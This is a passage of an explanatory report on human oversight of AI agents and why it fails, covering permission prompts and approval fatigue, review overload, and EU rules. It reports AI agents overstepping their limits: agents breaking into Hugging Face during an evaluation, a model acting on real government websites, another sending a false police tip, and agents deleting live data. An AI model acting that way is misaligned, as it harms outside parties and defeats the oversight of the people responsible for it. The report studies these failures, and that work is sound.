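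Cursor, a coding tool that rivals Anthropic's, is also moving away from prompts with a similar feature. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason as Anthropic, that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures, compared with 93% in the March post. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve them by reflex.

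The approval rate alone can't establish how many dangerous requests users catch. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous. Users who approve 97% of all requests refuse 300, and those 300 could include all ten dangerous requests or none, so the catch rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no when a request gives them something to think about. Some of the gap between 3% and 39% is reasonable, because people can reject a plan when they prefer a different design, but there is rarely much to disagree with in a request to run the project's tests.

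The 97% figure also excludes commands once a user has permanently allowed them, because they no longer produce a prompt. The remaining requests are probably less routine than average, so one might expect a careful reviewer to refuse more of them.

Users' own accounts suggest that many of them skim permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool.

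However, about three-quarters of them said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. Saving attention for risky requests makes sense, as long as users can tell which ones are risky.

Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against software that learns from past approvals. A user who has clicked "allow" fifty times may have been tired or in a hurry, and may not want the software to make that choice for them.

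### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure how many dangerous commands people stop. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

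The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
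| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and the check allowed it, the two together would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the human decisions to the check would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Part of the reason is that the testers refused only 5.2% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their refusals had been unrelated to whether the check blocked a command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

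This calculation applies to these testers' decisions, not to human review in general. A specialist who caught half of the 116 missed commands would have raised the combined rate to about 94.5%.

The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to insert the command. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would make up more of the later results, and some of the drop would come from that change in who was answering rather than from fatigue.

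Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. If a rule gave everyone a break after 20 prompts, most of those approvals would still happen.

### How far the result carries over

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the study to support a change in how the product works. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted every file. Programmers protecting their own work might read prompts more carefully, or less carefully because they want the result. The testers had no use for the code they produced, so the study can't show whether wanting the result makes people worse reviewers. It does suggest that people can review badly even when they don't need the result, although paid testers may have wanted to finish quickly.

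The study also does not include a count of the safe actions that were wrongly blocked. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate from March makes it unlikely that auto mode got its score this way, but that figure came from different actions and an earlier version of the check.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database.

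These sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode. Users may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual sessions look more harmful even if the two safeguards worked equally well. The marketing article *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), for example, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure.

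People did much better in an experiment with simpler requests, described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

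Yan's participants supervised the assistant in one of three ways:

| Method | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user | 53.9% |
| The user set standing rules in advance | about 40% |

A person asked to approve every action can therefore catch far more than 13.6%. The gap could exist partly because Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, finished in about 11 minutes, and saw an unrequested action more than a third of the time, which gave them good reason to stay alert. The two studies also measured different things, because approving an unrequested lounge pass isn't a mistake if the user wants it. When users had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

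The other two methods show where such safeguards can fail. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so a person had approved every one that went ahead. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make these people noticeably more careful. Those who set standing rules mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. An automated check that only decides when to ask depends heavily on how well people answer. Claude Code's auto mode depends less on people's answers, because when it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another approach.

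### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of that rise may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves, since Claude Code at that time asked for approval of each action by default.

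*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more, with the rate rising from 5% of turns to 9%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says, by contrast, that these users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still left the agent alone in 91% of turns. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may also do more in each turn, in which case 9% of turns could mean fewer interventions per action than before.

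*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in over a risky or destructive command. More frequent interruptions may therefore improve the work without doing much to prevent dangerous actions.

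In the same survey, developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful with commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing only the code can miss harm, because a command can expose a password or wipe a folder without leaving any trace in the finished code.

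Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom made up for it in other ways. These developers tended to scrutinize their agents' actions less, and there was no significant relationship between the freedom they gave and their use of safeguards such as restricted access.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. As with UpGuard's finding on employees with AI safety training, the better-informed people may be more aware of their lapses and more willing to admit them.

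All of these answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. The 65 respondents whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported less scrutiny than the others for six of the seven types of action. That result still deserves follow-up with real usage logs.

### Approving work that is hard to judge

A reviewer who reads every prompt can still approve a harmful action, because the prompt shows a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports partly to prompts that gave users too little information. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

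In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge an agent's finished work. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that the study's automatic checks didn't reveal. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

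Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that nothing was wrong at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the automatic checks, such as reading the code or trying an example. But many of these efforts couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would show this, but rerunning the example provided might not. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't realize what it meant.

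Python beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced Python programmers resolved 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In the study, a visible failure also seemed to keep people alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the finding holds up, a single success may restore the complacency that psychologists found in people monitoring older automation.

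Participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half of the study, up from 28% in the first. They had seen their first results by then, so feedback may have helped, but they had also had more practice.

Passi and Singh (2026) saw such an error during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, which they describe in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society. Scientists there were testing agents on routine analyses, and one task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent's answer fell within the accepted range, and the scientists first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

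In another task, the agent had to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. One of the programming languages involved counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph still looks plausible.

Passi and Singh argue that a person needs four things to oversee an agent effectively: knowledge of what it can and can't do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. They say companies tend to provide the chance to intervene but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable record of the agent's work. More detail alone doesn't help much. In one system they describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents,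 producing a 7,230-word log.

Their cases come from one laboratory. Passi also co-wrote the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the two works aren't independent. But the fly example doesn't depend on anyone's theory. Expert reviewers with time to look still nearly accepted the result.

### A better safeguard or a way out of one

A programmer who turns on auto mode avoids most of the friction of approving actions. An ordinary user who does this isn't claiming an exemption from a rule that binds others, because everyone on the same plan can use the setting and Anthropic makes it the default for its own staff.

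Using auto mode could become self-exemption inside a company, where administrators can set one default for the whole organisation or switch auto mode off. An administrator who required everyone else to approve each action but privately used auto mode to save time would be exempting themselves, even if auto mode were the safer choice.

Bypass mode removes the permission check without replacing it. Vorwerck says Nuro, a self-driving technology company, considered the mode too dangerous to permit, even though its engineers hated answering prompts. A programmer there who used it anyway would be using a workaround, or exempting themselves if their position let them get away with it.

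Whether auto mode is a better safeguard depends on what it replaces. It adds a check to the quarter of sessions that began in bypass mode, which had none. It should catch far more than users who click through prompts as the testers did. It may be a weaker safeguard than someone who reads and understands every command, as Anthropic said in March. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

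Some users seem to make this distinction in practice. The engineer at Gusto returns to manual checks for live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro does so when the agent reviews colleagues' code, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three kept manual checks where a mistake could hurt someone else. But these examples come from satisfied customers in a vendor's publicity, so they don't show how common this is.

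Auto mode restrains the agent much more than it restrains the user. The check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions can still switch to another mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic also has something like a dual role, because it measures how well the safeguard works, chooses the default, and benefits when customers get more done with its agents. It reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions and that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. A test would be more convincing if outside researchers ran it, had programmers review actions on their own projects, included commands that look alarming but are safe, and counted both wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

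The check also covers less than a good reviewer would. It tests whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, but not whether the work is right, so the single-fly analysis and the missing refunds would both have passed. Users could spend the time they save on reading plans and testing results, but auto mode doesn't require them to.

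## Human review when the organisation wants speed

Even a conscientious reviewer needs time, and the employer usually decides how much they get. Suppose a software team produces 300 changes a day and has four hours to review them. That leaves 48 seconds for each change. If management doubles the team's output without adding review time, each change gets 24 seconds.

The team in this example is as careful as before, but if a proper check takes five minutes, it can properly check only 48 changes a day, which is 16% of the original output and 8% of the doubled output. It could hire more reviewers, let a queue build up, have software do some of the checking, or approve changes that nobody has read properly. The last option is the easiest, and it's hard to spot from outside because every change is still marked as approved.

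Spatola (2026), a social psychologist, argues in the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets push people from scrutiny towards routine acceptance. If this is right, replacing a tired reviewer with a fresh one under the same target would achieve little.

The extra volume mostly reaches programmers as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before someone merges them into the project's shared code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analyses answers from 239 people, 77.8% of whom said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

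### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of doubling their productivity within 12 months by using AI, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

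The company met its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. He and his colleagues attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. They could not tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI, because AI reached everyone at once.

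The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests, as in the example where 48 seconds fell to 24.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
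| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total had tripled, these shares imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number that received a written comment from a person also rose by about two-thirds. As a group, the company's reviewers were doing more than before but covering a smaller share of the work.

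Careful review also stayed slow. Among merged pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before volume rose sharply, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. Company-wide delays shrank in 2026, but mainly because more pull requests skipped this kind of review. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

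Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. This suggests that human review declined more because there was too much to read than because of automation complacency.

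The company's managers increased their output the most. Adopting AI was associated with about 86% more pull requests for managers, compared with 27% to 42% for different grades of engineer. He and colleagues suggest that AI let managers who had written little code start contributing again. A manager who does this has a dual role, because they now have their own pull requests waiting for review.

### What the reverts leave out

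Developers often revert a change, meaning they undo it, when it causes trouble after merging. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the study, although one would expect less human review to let more bad changes through.

Nearly a year of records after the target, from a company whose engineers had strong reasons to hurry, is evidence against the simple view that less human review means worse software. The missing human reviews may never have caught much that would have led to a revert, or the automated reviewers may have caught it instead. The study can't separate these explanations because automated review reached all the developers at about the same time.

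But a revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. A repair would count as a bug fix instead, and He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with new defects or old ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is evidence against a surge in quick repairs. But this comparison leaves out repairs by colleagues and defects that took longer to surface.

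Some damage may not surface for years. Code can work while exposing customers' data, or grow so tangled that nobody can safely change it. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, and a team that loses this knowledge may not notice until something breaks. For these reasons, He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

The share of changes that are reverted also counts a misplaced button the same as a deleted customer database. And if a company merges three times as many changes and the same percentage go wrong, the share stays flat while customers face three times as many failures.

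### Cigna's claim denials

Companies were approving decisions in seconds before AI agents existed. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the US health insurer Cigna reviewed some medical bills. Software compared each bill with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for certain tests and procedures, and flagged those that didn't match. Cigna's doctors then signed off the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees.

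Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. That adds up to 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped design the process, said manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. Every month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

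Careful review would also have undermined the financial case for the denials. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected about 17,800 more denials a year and savings of $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than the usual process could cost.

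Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) said the process uses software to match codes and involves no artificial intelligence or algorithm. Cigna also says the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software automatically pays 94% of the bills it checks, and that patients have already been treated by the time it is used. It says the savings go to the employers and other clients that fund the health plans, and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Its lawyers told a court in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate.

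A quick signature does little harm if the code matching is almost always right. But the 94% figure counts the bills that Cigna paid, so it doesn't show how many denials were correct. One patient, himself a doctor, spent seven months getting Cigna to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that an outside reviewer eventually judged necessary. A second Cigna doctor had reviewed the case and upheld the denial, so more time doesn't guarantee a better decision. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would reveal few such errors.

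Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California threw out their main claim for benefits, and removed three plaintiffs after Cigna submitted evidence that their bills had never gone through the process. The judge let the others argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law. Under their health plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. The judge refused to read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025).

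That ruling addressed whether the lawsuit could continue and left the facts to be decided later. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a schedule under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

If Cigna is right that its medical directors gained nothing from a denial, they had no personal stake in the result, unlike a programmer waiting for an agent to finish. But an employer that counted their cases could still pressure them to hurry.

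### Too much to read before it is too hard to read

Researchers who study the supervision of advanced AI have long worried that a model might one day produce work no expert can judge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of work could overwhelm human oversight long before then. An expert may be able to understand any single piece of a model's work but not have time to understand all of it. Mistakes in the unread pieces, such as a faked test or a misunderstood requirement, then end up in whatever the team is building. If the team is building a new AI model, fixing a mistake may mean retraining the model.

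Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the later period. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others.

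If reviewers had written the same number of comments while the code grew by 183%, comments per line would have fallen to 35% of their old level. The figures therefore look roughly like a fixed amount of human attention spread over more code, although a median among regular contributors is only a loose guide to the total. AI tools may also write longer code that needs no more discussion, and automated reviewers may now make the simple comments that people used to make.

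People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that submitted pull requests in bulk. It fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

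These data show that volume is straining review, but not that volume becomes a problem before difficulty does. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people had only six short tasks to check and still missed most of the silent defects. Difficulty and volume also make each other worse. If a harder change takes ten minutes to check instead of five, the team with four hours can check 24 changes a day instead of 48.

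Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether anyone understands the work. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or code and call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people have to explain, without help from AI, what it does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. No single person needs to know everything, but someone has to understand each important part. If nobody understands one of those parts, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until it fixes the problem.

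Auditors could sample projects rather than read everything themselves. If the responsible people fail to understand a fraction *f* of a company's projects, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one such project is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 99% chance takes 17 audits when *f* is 25% and 90 when *f* is 5%.

No AI developer has tried these audits, and an auditor who depends on the company for income or access may hesitate to fail it. An engineer may also be able to explain a design and still have missed an error in it. But the audits would give engineers a reason not to approve work they haven't read, which a target for merged pull requests doesn't do.

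### Developers who rely on their own models

AI developers oversee their models by deciding how to train, test and restrict them, and they also use those models to do development work. According to Infobae, Anthropic stated in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

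As Bodkin and colleagues explain, "led" here means that the model completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the result. That person doesn't have to understand the result. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it's a rough guide, and neither number measures how carefully people check the work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, gives some idea of that: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

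Developers that use their current models to help build the next ones have a reason to avoid restricting the current ones, because a rule that slows a model down also slows that work. Some legal duties begin only when a company releases a model, so they don't counter this incentive during internal use.

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened an important restraint by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited the decision in a public statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November, according to The Next Web. The decision wasn't strictly self-exemption, because the commitments had bound only Anthropic and no one else still had to follow them. Dependence on Claude for research is also a weak explanation for it, since by Anthropic's own estimate Claude was leading less than 1% of that research at the time.

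Competition seems a more likely cause. If one company stops while its rivals carry on, it bears all the losses and the public gains little.

### Why developers sometimes hold back

Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their own work in ways that a developer that always put speed first would not have. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 9 October, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

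OpenAI and Anthropic both acted after incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios. The September pause came after another research model gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic acted after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

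The incidents probably made restraint easier in two ways. They gave each company a specific fault to fix, so managers could decide when it was safe to resume. OpenAI restarted training after 11 days and now runs it without live internet access. A commitment to pause until a model is safe has no such obvious end. The incidents also affected outsiders, who could complain, sue or tell the press, so the developers bore more of the consequences of their own failures.

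The restrictions also caused fairly little disruption. Employees can keep using existing models for their work while training is paused. Anthropic's suspension covered evaluations, although some of the unintended actions had happened during other internal use. Cutting off internet access for that use too would presumably have slowed its staff down much more.

Three decisions at two companies are too few to show what makes a developer hold back. Other pressures, such as the prospect of new laws, may have mattered as much as the incidents. But if developers mainly hold back after an incident, somebody has to notice the incident first. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The website's filters marked it as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

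## What laws require of overseers and whom they exempt

If developers tighten their rules mainly after an incident, they act too late to prevent the first harm. Legislators have tried to require oversight in advance. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's examples include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. A programmer's coding agent usually falls outside this category, so the rules don't cover most permission prompts.

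### The AI Act's oversight rules

Article 14 of the Act applies to the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias);
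- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system poses a risk. Both articles put their duties on organisations, and neither specifies how carefully the employee who does the overseeing must check.

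The duty on automation bias is weak. A provider has to help overseers stay aware of the problem, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are probably the main users of these systems, so governments can exempt their own agencies where the rule would matter most.

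None of these duties applies yet. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the start date for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then only the standard on quality management was ready. Companies that follow an official standard can presume that they comply with the rules it covers, so without the other standards they have little guidance on what effective oversight means. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments mostly cosmetic and says they only bought time.

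### Decisions made solely by machines

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

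Because the right covers only decisions made *solely* by machines, an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee sign each one. Regulators and courts have resisted this. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating some drivers' accounts. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

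These rulings make it harder to use a nominal reviewer. They don't specify how much time a genuine reviewer needs, so an employer could still set a pace at which qualified staff approve nearly everything.

### Overseers who gain from approving

The four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed show what the AI Act leaves out.

| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 require |
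|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority, and the means to override or stop the system |
| Epistemic access | Competence, training and output that people can interpret |
| Self-control | Help in staying aware of automation bias, and "necessary support" |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing specific |

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a manager who has to fill 40 posts by Friday could oversee the software that ranks the applicants, as long as the manager is competent and trained and has the authority to overrule it. The article expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff for this work. Neither Article 26 nor Article 22 of the GDPR mentions the reviewer's interests. Requiring two people to confirm a biometric match doesn't remove the conflict of interest if both want the case closed.

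Article 26 comes closest to addressing it, in a rule about police searches of recorded footage. When police use AI to look for a particular suspect, they generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. If they are refused, they must stop the search and delete the linked data. This gives the decision to someone outside the investigation. Police don't need authorisation when they use AI to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the offence.

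Article 38 of the GDPR, another EU law, lets a data protection officer do other jobs but requires the employer to make sure those jobs don't create a conflict of interest. Legislators could have written a similar rule for people who oversee high-risk AI. One reason not to is that the person who knows a task best is often the person who needs it done, and a small company may have nobody else who could judge the output.

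### Whether requiring a human makes things worse

Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that they fail in two ways. First, people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and overriding only those. Second, requiring oversight makes it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm. An agency that would struggle to defend a system with a high error rate can point to the employee who checks its output. If the employee misses an error, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee, who had little control over the design or the workload.

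The results from Anthropic's testers and from doctors given wrong advice support the first part. The second part is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the requirement. Cigna's defence of its claim denials is consistent with it, since the company could say that a medical director had signed each one. But this is one case from a private insurer, and Cigna might have used the software anyway.

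The best reply to Green is that the AI Act doesn't let a human reviewer make up for a bad system. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met those requirements. Removing the human would also leave nobody who could reverse a decision. A reviewer who misses errors in routine cases may still catch one when someone complains, because that person has a reason to explain what went wrong.

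This reply shows that a law can require human oversight in addition to other safeguards. Green worries that officials treat oversight as a replacement in practice, which a well-drafted law can't rule out. The two positions are closer than they look, however, because Green still wants algorithms to be supervised. He wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system. A regulator could read the word "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring much the same thing, and ask for measurements of what share of errors overseers catch instead of a description of their job.

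### Models that companies use themselves

Other laws target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Developers use these models heavily for their own work, often before anyone else can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four sets of rules treat this internal use: the AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a bill in the US Congress. It describes three gaps as of January 2026.

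- **Unclear scope.** It may be uncertain whether a rule covers a model that never leaves the company. The congressional bill bans deployment that breaks its rules, but defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. The ban therefore can't stop a company from using a model itself.
- **Fixed checkpoints.** Internal models can change all the time. A company might assess a model in January and then give it more training and new tools every week in February. If the company judges each change too small to report, regulators may hear nothing until the next scheduled summary, even if the changes add up to a much more capable model.
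- **Missing information.** A public release attracts users, researchers and journalists who notice problems, whereas internal use doesn't. California and New York require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks, but not the test results behind them, and neither state has an independent way to verify the summaries.

Section 22757.12(a)(4) of SB 53 illustrates the first gap. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover how they review their assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively".

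Suppose 20 researchers start testing a new model in week one. By week three, 300 engineers use it to write code, and by week six it runs training experiments overnight with little supervision. The company decides whether "extensively" refers to the number of users, the amount of work or the model's freedom to act, so the review could be due in any of those weeks. If the company settles on week six, the engineers will have relied on the model for three weeks before the review, and stopping its use will be much more disruptive than in week one.

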